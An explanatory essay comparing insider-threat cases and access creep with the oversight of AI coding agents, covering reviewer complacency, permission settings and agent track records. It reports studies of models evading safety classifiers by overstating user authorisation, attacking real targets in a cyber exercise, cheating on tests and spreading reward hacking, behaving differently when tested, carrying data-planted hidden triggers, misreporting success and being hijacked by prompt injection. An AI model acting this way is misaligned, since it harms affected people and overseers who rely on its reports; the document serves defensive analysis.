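In July 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through the fences at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, and reached the building that stores its highly enriched uranium. They set off alarms on the way, but the guards were used to false alarms, often from wildlife, and some of the cameras they needed to check the cause weren't working. The Energy Department's inspector general found that guards who heard the activists hammering on the wall assumed the noise came from maintenance workers.

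Y-12 is a useful case because the detection system worked but the guards didn't respond. It doesn't show misplaced trust in an insider, since the activists were outsiders. If 999 in 1,000 alarms come from animals, a guard who always assumes the cause is an animal will be right 99.9% of the time but provide no protection. More sensors would have made this worse unless the guards could also check each alarm quickly.

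*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) applies similar reasoning to coding agents, where a system that refers 500 actions a day to a person may give less protection than one that refers five. Reviewers also disagree about what to stop. When several people labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not, their agreement scored only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A company therefore can't assume that a fresh, attentive reviewer would catch every action a colleague would consider dangerous.

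#### The same effects with AI agents

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, come closest to repeating the older complacency research with a modern agent. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One described checking the system's work at first, but added, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others gave the agent a task and left to do something else, or watched YouTube while it worked. Another started paying more attention again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

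The researchers then gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it contained a defect that the available checks didn't reveal. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some of them had checked the code, but only with generic checks that couldn't have exposed the problem.

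This experiment is better evidence that people miss silent defects than that they miss more of them as trust grows. Evidence for the second claim comes mainly from the interviews, which also offer a reasonable defence of checking less. People said they took more care when the stakes were high, and some deliberately skipped checks on work that didn't matter much, which is sensible if they judge the stakes correctly. But another interviewee said that when busy, they might not even realise they had stopped checking.

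In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, the testers caught fewer of the dangerous commands the longer a session went on. The test resembles the 1% condition in the luggage experiment, with one dangerous command in a long series of harmless ones, but the testers missed a far larger share than the luggage volunteers did. One likely reason is that the volunteers knew what to look for, while the testers didn't know the test measured whether they would stop a dangerous command. The decline over a session could come from growing trust, tiredness, or boredom, and the test can't separate them.

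A break might help a tired reviewer but would do little for one who has concluded that the agent is safe. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when reviewers trust the output too much, tire of repeated requests and eventually lose the skills they need to judge the work. All of this can happen before any visible failure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) adds that the volume of AI output may overwhelm reviewers long before AI produces work that experts can't understand.

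An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, and the classifier in the permission test blocked dangerous commands at the same rate however long the session lasted. But it has a weakness that resembles misplaced trust. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses the developers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to, sometimes because the user had approved something similar before.

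### What people do as they get used to an agent

The widely repeated figure that users of Claude Code accept 93% of its permission prompts comes originally from the same engineering post. By August 2026 Anthropic was giving the figure as 97%. Neither number shows that people are careless, because the approval rate would also be 97% if users rejected exactly the 3% of commands that were harmful. The rise doesn't show that people became less careful either, since the agent may have improved and the users may be different people.

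The settings users choose are more revealing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules allowed anything written in Python or a similar language, which is almost the same as allowing everything. About 62% of users had ever turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Turning off prompts removes even the chance that a tired reviewer will pay attention to the next one.

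Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has the best data on how supervision changes with experience. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of Claude Code sessions ran with full auto-approval, meaning without any manual approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. Counting a turn as the period from when Claude starts working to when it stops, users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%.

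These figures could reflect a decline in oversight, in which people approve actions one by one while the agent is new to them, then stop as they grow comfortable. The trust trap would predict this, and a user who has stopped checking will find fewer reasons to start again.

Anthropic prefers a different explanation, that experienced users supervise differently. New users check each action beforehand, so they have little need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, because someone who has used an agent for months is probably better at noticing when it is heading in the wrong direction. If people were losing interest, they would probably interrupt less.

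However, the rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of watching than it looks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarised the same data as showing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Interruptions nearly doubled, from 5% to 9% of turns, but users still left 91% of turns uninterrupted.

People also interrupt for many reasons unrelated to safety. The most common reason in Anthropic's sample, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, which may include catching mistakes. Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, users already had enough help to continue alone, in 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their minds about what they wanted. Claude sorted the reasons, so the shares are approximate.

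The average may also not show where the interruptions happen. Suppose 40% of an experienced user's turns are in auto-approved sessions. If that person interrupts 15% of turns in the other sessions and none in the auto-approved ones, the overall rate is still 9%, but they are watching closely only when the software already asks for approval.

Longer turns create a similar problem. If a new user's typical turn contains 10 actions and an experienced user's contains 20, interrupting 5% and 9% of turns respectively means 5 and 4.5 interruptions per 1,000 actions. Those turn lengths are invented, but the longest 0.1% of real turns went from at least about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to more than 45 minutes by early January. Anthropic suggests that growing trust is one reason, along with more ambitious tasks and product improvements. Dissanayake's interviewees talked about doing other things, so it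 seems unlikely that many people watch a screen attentively for 45 minutes.

Other explanations involve neither decay nor better supervision. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The software also asked for approval by default, so some of the rise in auto-approval may just be people finding the setting they wanted. The heaviest users are also unusual. The auto-approval data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. People who like to leave an agent running may be the ones who use it that much, so the curve may partly compare different people instead of showing how anyone changed.

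Two other results from the same study are just as hard to interpret. Between August and December, average interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Intervening less could be a sensible response to a better agent. Across other companies' agents, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Approving every step is less practical on a long task, but people were still least involved where the work was hardest to check.

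To tell whether users' oversight is decaying or they are supervising in a better way, a researcher would need to follow the same users from their first session, on tasks of similar difficulty, and measure the share of the agent's attempted harmful actions that they stop. Seeded tests could supply the missing count of attempts. The share stopped should hold steady or rise with experience if users are getting better at supervising, including in auto-approved sessions, and should fall if oversight is decaying, even while interruptions increase.

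The timing of interruptions would also help show whether people are supervising the agent. Someone who interrupts two seconds after the agent starts deleting files is supervising it, but the 9% counts that interruption the same as one from someone who comes back ten minutes later and finds the files gone.

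## How access accumulates

Limits on access still work when nobody is watching, but they tend to loosen over the years. The usual cause is access creep, the build-up of permissions that someone granted for a purpose and nobody removed. The result is standing access, permission that stays in force when no task needs it.

### How it happens to people

Suppose an accountant joins a company with permission to read invoices. In her first year she helps it move to a new bank, so the IT department lets her edit suppliers' account details. She keeps that permission after the project ends. She then transfers to purchasing, where she has to create new suppliers. Her new manager requests that access on her first day there, but her old manager has no reason to think about what she can still do. One evening the only person who can approve payments is on a plane, so IT gives her approval rights to get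 the salaries out on time. Nobody makes a note to remove those rights afterward.

Each of these decisions was reasonable, but together they let the accountant invent a supplier, enter her own bank details and approve the payment. No manager would have agreed to that as a single request. Companies normally prevent it through separation of duties, splitting a risky process so that no one person can complete it. Gardner and colleagues treat separation of duties and least privilege as one best practice, and the accountant's case shows why they belong together. The number of possible combinations also grows much faster than the number of permissions. Eight permissions form 28 pairs, and 80 form 3,160.

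Permissions accumulate because employees complain quickly when they can't open a file but don't notice when they have access they no longer need. Removing old access is also risky, because the IT department often can't tell whether something important depends on it.

### What Jérôme Kerviel could reach

Jérôme Kerviel appears to be a textbook case of accumulated access. He joined the French bank Société Générale in 2000 and spent about five years in its middle offices, which record and check traders' deals, before becoming a trader. In January 2008 the bank discovered that he had secretly bet €49 billion on European share indices. It lost €6.4 billion closing the position, or €4.9 billion after subtracting his hidden profits from 2007. According to The CFO's *Trade secrets*, Kerviel could still get into the back-office systems through his old log-ins. If so, the bank forgot to remove his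 old access when he changed jobs.

The official findings don't support that version, although the bank first told a similar story. Société Générale's *Explanatory note about the exceptional fraud* (2008), published three days after the bank announced the loss, said he had misappropriated colleagues' access codes to cancel some trades. Less than a month later, the bank's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008) conceded that none of the seven suspected cases had been proven, because the bank's task force had misread the evidence. The inspectors' final report, Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), found no sign that he had used anyone else's ID without their knowledge.

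Kerviel mostly used access that came with his own job. The French banking regulator's decision, in the *Bulletin officiel du CECEI et de la Commission bancaire* (2008), found that traders on his desk had very wide rights to create, change and delete trades in the bank's software. The bank was already working to stop traders entering deals themselves, but it didn't plan to cover his desk until 2008. Kerviel entered fictitious trades that appeared to cancel out his real ones, then deleted them before anyone checked. The inspectors counted 947 of these, plus 115 made-up pairs of purchases and sales that hid his profits. The software also let him record provisions, a type of accounting correction meant for trading assistants. That access may have mattered less, since his assistant entered seven of the largest provisions. The inspectors suspected collusion and left the question to the courts.

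This makes Kerviel less like the accountant and more like Robert Hanssen, who learned secrets in an unrestricted file room. A trader hired to the desk from outside the bank would have had the same broad access rights. The case is therefore good evidence that standing access is dangerous, but poor evidence that Kerviel's access accumulated as he changed jobs.

Kerviel's earlier work probably did help him in another way, by teaching him when the checks took place. An IT department can't revoke that knowledge when someone changes jobs. The bank didn't seek confirmation of trades with a late start date until a few days before that date. It reconciled trades with one of its own subsidiaries only once a month, and checked provisions only at the end of the month. He entered his first known fraudulent provision on 23 July 2007, and it was gone by 25 July.

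But the bank had an interest in making him sound exceptionally well prepared, and the finance minister's *Rapport au Premier ministre concernant les enseignements à tirer des événements* (2008) attributed the point to the bank without endorsing it. Some of the checks he supposedly evaded didn't exist. For example, nobody reviewed cancelled trades, and the bank had dropped its daily check on provisions in 2006 after automating the monthly one. The Commission bancaire found serious failings that went beyond individual mistakes, reprimanded the bank and fined it €4 million.

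The case did involve one form of creep, but no computer system recorded it. From November 2004, Kerviel's manager tolerated him making bets that he opened and closed within a day, although they were unrelated to his assignment and his seniority didn't justify them. Société Générale's inspectors found no written limit on these bets. The manager resigned in January 2007, and the bank didn't replace him until April. In the meantime, Kerviel built up a hidden position of about €5.5 billion. An informal exception like this is especially hard to withdraw because a new manager can't look it up.

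The bank also struggled to remove access after the fraud. PwC (2008), which reviewed the repairs, found that by the end of April the bank had finished removing traders' ability to change data in only one of three middle-office applications. The second needed new software first, and the third still had numerous exceptions. The target for finishing was June 2009, about 17 months after the fraud was discovered. A company that had not just lost €4.9 billion, as this bank had, would presumably treat the work as less urgent.

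### How agents collect access

The coding agent from the earlier example could skip the accountant's slow build-up of access. Many agents run under the account of the person who uses them, so an engineer who has collected 80 permissions over ten years passes all 80 to the agent on its first day. A post that the training company QA sponsored on the site of ISACA, a professional association, calls this inherited access one of the biggest risks with agents. Inherited access also creates what the post calls an attribution gap. If the agent has no identity of its own, the company can't tell from the logs whether the agent or the engineer did something, and it can't restrict one without restricting the other.

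The agent's access can then grow in several ways:

- **Long-lived tokens.** The engineer creates a token so that the agent can work overnight without anyone logging in. If it has no expiry date, it works until somebody remembers to revoke it, perhaps long after the engineer has left.
- **New tool connections.** Someone connects the agent to the support inbox so that it can read bug reports. The agent could already change code, so a stranger who emails the company now has a possible route to the code through prompt injection. Neither permission created that route alone.
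- **Stored memory.** Some agents keep notes between sessions. A note might contain a password, or a line such as "the owner lets me restart the server without asking". Removing the permission doesn't delete the note, and the agent may act on it months later. Anthropic's classifier made a related mistake when it took a user's approval of one action as consent to a similar one.
- **Access passed on to other agents.** The coding agent gives part of a job to a second agent, along with its token. If they share the token, revoking it stops both, which makes people reluctant to do it. If the first agent issued a new token instead, the second may keep working after the company has shut down the first.

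The accountant built up her access over several years, through a transfer and an emergency, but an engineer could give an agent the same access in an afternoon.

Two incidents from 2026 show how standing access can make a failure worse. At PocketOS, a narrower token would have kept the agent from reaching the production database, though it wouldn't have prevented the agent's bad decision.

In the other incident, an intruder broke into Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies. According to a timeline by the security company Trend Micro, the attacker used a stolen token to enter a Vercel employee's Google Workspace account in about March 2026. Vercel and the AI company Context.ai both confirmed this, and Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, named Context.ai in his public account of the breach. The attacker moved from the employee's account into Vercel's internal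 systems and began listing customers' environment variables, settings that often include passwords and keys for other systems. One customer said OpenAI had warned of a leaked key on 10 April, nine days before Vercel published its security bulletin, but that customer is Trend Micro's only source for the claim.

The Vercel case shows how much access one token can give when each system it opens holds credentials for others. An agent with the same token could have followed the same path by mistake. The case doesn't prove access creep, though, because no agent misbehaved and Trend Micro's timeline doesn't establish whether the employee still needed the connection.

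### A model of the build-up

A simple model shows why slow removal matters so much. Suppose an agent receives g new permissions a month, and the company removes a share r of those it holds. Its holdings stop growing when removals match additions, which happens when r times the holdings equals g. The agent therefore settles at:

holdings = g / r

If an agent gains four permissions a month and loses 5% of those it holds each month, its total levels off at 80, compared with 8 if it loses 50%. At 5% removal, most of the growth comes early, with the agent holding about 37 permissions after one year and 76 after five. A long-serving agent therefore has far more access than a new one, but barely more than one with five years' service.

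If permissions instead expire automatically after T months, the agent holds only the g × T permissions granted in the last T months. With four granted a month and expiry after three months, it holds 12.

Many companies rely on a yearly review instead, and its value depends almost entirely on how much access the reviewer removes. The table assumes four new permissions a month. For the yearly reviews, it shows the number of permissions held just before the review.

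| Rule | After 1 year | After 5 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% removed each month | 37 | 76 | 80 |
| 50% removed each month | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Yearly review removes 90% | 48 | 53 | 53 |
| Yearly review removes 5% | 48 | 217 | 960 |
| Expiry after 3 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Expiry after 1 month | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Even with a strict yearly review, the agent holds about 50 permissions by the time each review happens. Making permissions expire works better, but only if people don't renew everything out of habit. If permissions expire monthly and someone renews 95% of them each time, the average permission lasts 20 months and the agent is back to holding 80.

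The model's main weakness is that it counts all permissions equally. One token with full control of the cloud account can allow more damage than 80 permissions to read documents. A company should therefore also consider the worst thing each permission allows, as in the earlier calculation of expected loss.

### Keeping access down

The standard remedy is least privilege, which NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, applies to people and to software acting on their behalf. The catalogue also has a control for each step in the accountant's story. Under these controls, an organisation confirms that people who change jobs still need their old access, reviews privileges at regular intervals, and automatically disables temporary and emergency accounts.

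OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, extends the idea to "Least Agency". As the post on ISACA's site explains, this also restricts how often an agent can act and where it can run. For example, a coding agent might be allowed to restart a test server, but only twice an hour.

Task-limited access applies least privilege over time. When the coding agent starts a task, a system outside its control gives it a token that covers only that task's files and expires when the task ends. If the agent needs to read a production log, it asks for half an hour of read access. In the model, four such permissions a month add up to almost nothing, because the agent rarely holds any for long. Harm is still possible during the half hour, but a token stolen the next day no longer works.

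Recertification is a periodic review in which a manager confirms that each person or agent still needs each permission. Managers often approve the whole list without reading it. A manager with eight staff who each hold 80 permissions has 640 lines to check, which takes more than five hours at 30 seconds a line, and many of the lines will be technical names that mean nothing to her. She also has little incentive to remove permissions, because a colleague who loses one they need will quickly complain. Leaving an unneeded permission in place will probably have no consequences, and if it does, she will share the blame with the many others who signed off.

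At Société Générale, too, during the months when Kerviel's desk had no manager, the most senior trader formally validated most of the monthly earnings without any effective control. In March 2007, Kerviel validated the earnings of his own main trading account. The forms were complete, so anyone who only counted them would have thought the process was working.

A company can make the review easier by showing when each permission was last used and by removing any that the manager doesn't choose to keep. Expiry also helps by shortening the list. With 8 permissions per person instead of 80, the same manager could finish in about half an hour.

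### What narrow access costs

One objection to narrow access is that it makes agents less useful. People deploy an agent partly because they don't know in advance which files or systems a job will need. An agent tracing a bug may have to follow it from the code to the logs to the billing system, and if it has to wait for a person at each step, the engineer might as well do the work. Constant permission requests also lead people to turn the requests off, as many Claude Code users did, so a company that sets access too narrowly may push its staff into granting far too much access.

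Société Générale had these problems when it tightened its controls. PwC found that some of the new controls flagged routine trades along with suspicious ones, which made more work for the people checking them. Some traders also made very large trades without the prior approval that the bank now required.

How much narrow access hinders agents will vary a great deal with the work, and Zhang and Zhang haven't yet measured this for their fixed ceiling. The owner of the coding agent could measure it by running the same batch of tasks on the test copy with broad access and then with narrow access, and counting how many stall each time.

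Suppose narrow access stalls 20 of the agent's 1,000 tasks a month, and an engineer paid $100 an hour spends 15 minutes resolving each one. That costs $500 a month. If narrow access also limits the worst possible loss to $1,000 instead of $1 million, it is worth the cost when the chance of such a loss is above about one in 2,000 each month. If half the tasks stall, the cost rises to $12,500 a month, and the chance must be above about one in 80. A company in that position has a fair case for wider access, though it should first check whether a few missing permissions are causing most of the delays.

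A long track record can help a company decide which permissions to remove, even if it is weak evidence about whether the agent would abuse its access. The logs of several thousand tasks show which permissions the agent has used, and the company can remove most of the others without slowing it down. The exceptions are permissions for rare jobs, such as restoring a backup or closing the accounts at the end of the year. These may go unused for months and are often among the most powerful, so the agent should ask for them when the job comes up.

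## How far an AI agent's record resembles an employee's

Betrayal by a trusted employee usually takes a motive, an opportunity and lax supervision. Robert Hanssen wanted money, had access to the FBI's most sensitive files, and worked where nobody read the audit trails. A coding agent can easily have the same kind of access and equally inattentive supervisors, but it has no obvious reason to want money.

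### Motive, opportunity and lapse

An agent resembles an employee least in motive. It has no debts, never gets divorced and doesn't resent a demotion. This weakens the strong form of the thesis, that time itself adds danger. An employee can change for the worse in any year of service, but a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, stay fixed until someone retrains or replaces the model. An agent that has run on the same model for two years has had no chance to change in this way, unless something has built up in its memory.

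However, the task itself can work like a motive. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model also attempted a supply-chain attack on targets unrelated to the exercise, meaning an attack through software or services they rely on.

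Anthropic found a milder version of this when it monitored internal use of a later model, Mythos 5.1. Its *System Card* (2026) describes rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and Anthropic concluded that they served the user's task and no independent goal. That is reassuring about hidden aims. But if a hard task is enough of a motive, an agent can have that motive on its first day as easily as in its second year, so its owner should worry more about difficult tasks than about long service.

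An AI agent with an employee's access has the same opportunity to misuse it, since a token that opens the production database works equally well for a person or a program. Reviewers also scrutinize an agent less as they get used to its reliability, much as they do with a colleague.

### Whose record is it?

An employee who gets a new computer and a new manager is still the same person. An agent is a combination of a model, instructions, tools and memory, and changing any of these can make its earlier record a poor guide to its future behavior.

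Models change quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 is dated June 9. The card for version 5.1 followed on September 1, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on November 9. Version 5 was therefore the latest for about 12 weeks, and version 5.1 for about 10. The Cloud Security Alliance's ladder takes at least 14 weeks to climb. At that pace, a company that installed each new version on release could not take an agent from the bottom to the top on a single model.

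Suppose the coding agent has completed 10,000 clean tasks, but only the last 1,000 with its current model. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.03% for the whole record and 0.3% for the current model. The right figure is probably between them, because successive models from one developer have a lot in common. But a newer model can be much worse in one respect. In coding tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, an automated attacker succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts to hijack Fable 5.1, compared with 0.3% for Claude Sonnet 5. A company that upgraded from Sonnet 5 to Fable 5.1 would get a more capable agent, but one that this attacker could hijack about 30 times as often.

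The owner may not know which model did the work. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when safety filters flagged a prompt to Fable 5, Claude Code passed it to an older model, Opus 4.8, and recorded the switch in a separate log event. In another of Gray Swan's tests, about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs switched models this way. The older model resisted attacks equally well in that test, but in a broader audit Anthropic found that switching made behaviour slightly worse. Gray Swan also found that some runs it had labelled "without thinking" had used the models' thinking mode, because a default setting had changed. A company without specialist testers could easily make the same mistake about its own agent.

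Small changes to instructions can matter as much. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems whose tests they could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. When one added sentence said that code counts as accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it. The agents without the sentence also belonged to teams, but in a separate experiment, agents working alone without it cheated at a similar rate, 7%.

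Memory had a similar effect. Among agents that had seen a teammate's successful cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Restarting the agent therefore removed most of the difference, whereas an employee's bad habit is hard to undo.

Tools can also make a harmless failure harmful. Without an internet connection, Mythos 5 couldn't have reached anyone outside AISI's simulated network.

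### Many copies with the same faults

If a company runs 20 copies of the coding agent and each completes 500 tasks a week, it has a record of 10,000 tasks after one week. Twenty employees would take far longer to complete that many, but their record would cover 20 different characters rather than the one the copies share.

Suppose any given employee has a 1% chance of having a serious hidden fault, and an AI model has the same chance. Among 20 unrelated employees, there is about an 18% chance that at least one has the fault, but almost no chance that they all do. If a company uses 20 copies of the model instead, there is a 99% chance that none has the fault and a 1% chance that all 20 do. The company will usually be better off with the copies, but its worst case with them is much worse.

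Shared faults also make it less useful to have one worker check another. If two reviewers each miss a tenth of bad changes, and they miss them independently, only one in 100 gets past both. If they are copies that miss the same tenth, one in ten still gets through. A model may also favour its copies. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to grade examples of bad behaviour, it scored them more leniently if told that a copy of Claude had produced them, but the difference was only 0.1 points on a ten-point scale. The greater danger is mistakes that the model doesn't recognise, since copies can be good at catching those it does. In one of Vaid's experiments, a reviewer running on the same model as the workers approved just one of 172 cheats.

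### Content from outsiders

A fraudulent email fools some employees but not all of them. An attacker who finds an email that hijacks one copy of an agent can send it to a thousand inboxes and, as Anthropic points out, compromise every agent that summarises it. Those agents may have perfect records before the attack and work normally again on the next task.

The chance of an agent being hijacked depends heavily on the test. On a Gray Swan benchmark of attacks collected from public competitions, an attacker had a 0.1% chance of hijacking Fable 5.1 with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. Against other developers' models, the chance with 15 attempts was 9.2% for the strongest and between 24% and 53% for most. But Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give false confidence. The automated attacker in the coding tests succeeded at least once against Fable 5.1 in 31 of 40 scenarios, or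 in 18 when Anthropic switched on software that looks for injected instructions. Gray Swan had trained that attacker on the same scenarios and allowed it 200 tries at each, more than most real attackers could make unnoticed.

Low averages can also mislead. If 999 attacks out of 1,000 always fail and one always works, the average success rate is 0.1%, but an attacker who knows the one that works will succeed every time.

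### Does good behaviour in tests predict good behaviour at work?

A company that doesn't trust a record of routine work can test the agent instead, but the agent may recognise the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them to tell the two apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest commercial model in each family did best. These scores show that models can tell the difference when asked, but not that they think about it unprompted or act on it.

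There is some evidence that recognising a test affects what AI models do. Anthropic examined audit transcripts with tools that read a model's internal state, and linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of how the model's behaviour changed. The 43% could include cases where the model became more careful as well as cases where it became more reckless.

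*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on whether models cheat less when told they are being tested. In one programming environment with a tempting shortcut, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds, an owner who relied on openly labelled tests would underestimate Fable 5.2's cheating in that environment almost fivefold, even though the same tests were nearly accurate for Fable 5.1.

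Thinking that a situation is only a test can also make behaviour worse. Järviniemi and colleagues put Mythos 5 back into simulated copies of the AISI exercise and found that it often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, and recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

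The effect may still be small for many models. Anthropic reported only modest behavioural effects when it released Claude Sonnet 5, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much the same as usual. But evaluators have sometimes held back results because of the problem. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic explaining why it did not publish full results from blackmail and other extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had often remarked that it was in a test. The owner of the coding agent could run the same tests with and without a label. Matching results would be some reason to trust them, though the agent might have recognised the unlabelled tests too.

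### Cheating that spreads between agents

A good record from working alone may not last once an agent joins a team. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each model session that submitted work as one agent, and registered the predictions in advance. Each problem came with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code to give the wrong answer that the test expected.

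In teams with a shared file of earlier submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some of that gap could reflect problems that were easier to cheat on, since teammates worked on the same ones. But Vaid also ran an experiment that controlled how many accepted cheats were in the file:

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in view | With one | With three |
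|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Catching a cheat reduced later cheating but did not stop it. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all the cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it.

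This resembles the way insiders grow bolder in CERT's models, but it can happen much faster. An employee might take months to learn that small violations go unnoticed, while these agents could learn it from someone else's violation, recorded in a file they had just opened. A lapse in oversight of one agent can therefore lead others with clean records to misbehave.

Some of the experimental results are also encouraging. Vaid planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, but on the second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so its good behaviour when working alone reliably predicted its behaviour in a team.

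Vaid notes that another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the set-up. All the tasks involved programming with a faulty test. Most of the experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. In ordinary work, agents can usually succeed honestly, and cheating may spread much less.

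### Hidden behaviour from training data

Some bad behaviour may be missing from the record because nothing has triggered it yet. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can create this kind of hidden behaviour even if the suspicious part of the data looks harmless when tested alone.

In their simplest experiment, they told a small model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A copy of the original model trained on these lists never answered in German. They then trained another copy on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones written for other users. This copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

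They suggest that the ordinary lists provided a contrast. In the first set, the number task and the name Michael always appeared together, so training tended to link German with the task. The ordinary lists had the same task without any German influence, so the name became the better explanation for that influence.

A harmful trait behaved similarly. The researchers trained a model on examples of gaming a grading script, each with an instruction to care only about passing. Under that instruction, 6.7% of its answers to other questions were misaligned, close to the untrained model's 4.3%. When they mixed in clean examples, so that only a fifth of the data was bad, the rate under that instruction rose to 15.7%, but under an ordinary instruction it was 4.5%. A company that used the agent only with ordinary instructions would see almost nothing wrong. Even from a million clean tasks, it would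 learn little about the hidden behaviour, just as it would learn little about an opportunist that never had a chance to misbehave.

Clarke and colleagues used two small language models and a simple image classifier, with data constructed for the purpose. They haven't tested the initial training of a model or full retraining of a large one, and the 15.7% comes from the point in each run where misalignment was highest. The study therefore shows that such behaviour is possible, but not that any commercial agent has it. A company that trains an agent on its own data should still test the finished model, because checking each batch of data separately could miss the problem.

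### What an agent's record can offer that an employee's can't

Researchers can do something close to putting an agent back in an earlier situation and changing one detail. The FBI couldn't test what Hanssen would have done in 1979 if someone had locked the file room. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the AISI exercise to investigate why Mythos 5 had attacked, and Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Such replays can show what caused a bad action, and whether a good action depended on some detail that will be missing next time.

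Companies can also test agents in bulk. Anthropic ran about 4,100 investigations of each model in its behavioural audit. If none of them had turned up a particular behaviour, the rule of three would put its rate below about 0.07%. Because the investigations used only about 2,100 sets of starting instructions, 0.14% would be a more cautious bound. Either bound is far lower than an employer could establish by staging temptations for a new recruit.

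An agent's actions can leave a complete log, while Hanssen's breaches were never recorded in his file. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, searched 8,600 real coding sessions. About 2% contained severe misreporting of success, and about 2% contained severe evasion of monitoring. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then announced that it had converted the tests. A company can later search such logs for types of violation that nobody had thought of at the time, but the logs are useless if nobody checks them.

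Developers can sometimes examine the model's internal state as well. An early version of Mythos 5.1 once wrote that a game strategy had won decisively in its test runs, though it had no way to run code in that session. Anthropic's readouts of its internal state indicated that it was making this up. Most companies that use commercial models can't examine internal states themselves, and the method is still new.

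Constant monitoring also causes fewer personal difficulties with an agent than with an employee. A manager may hesitate to ask a developer for backups, as in Band and colleagues' case, but asking an agent offends nobody. Logging an agent's work around the clock doesn't intrude on its private life or lead it to quit. The company still has to protect the customers and staff whose messages end up in the logs.

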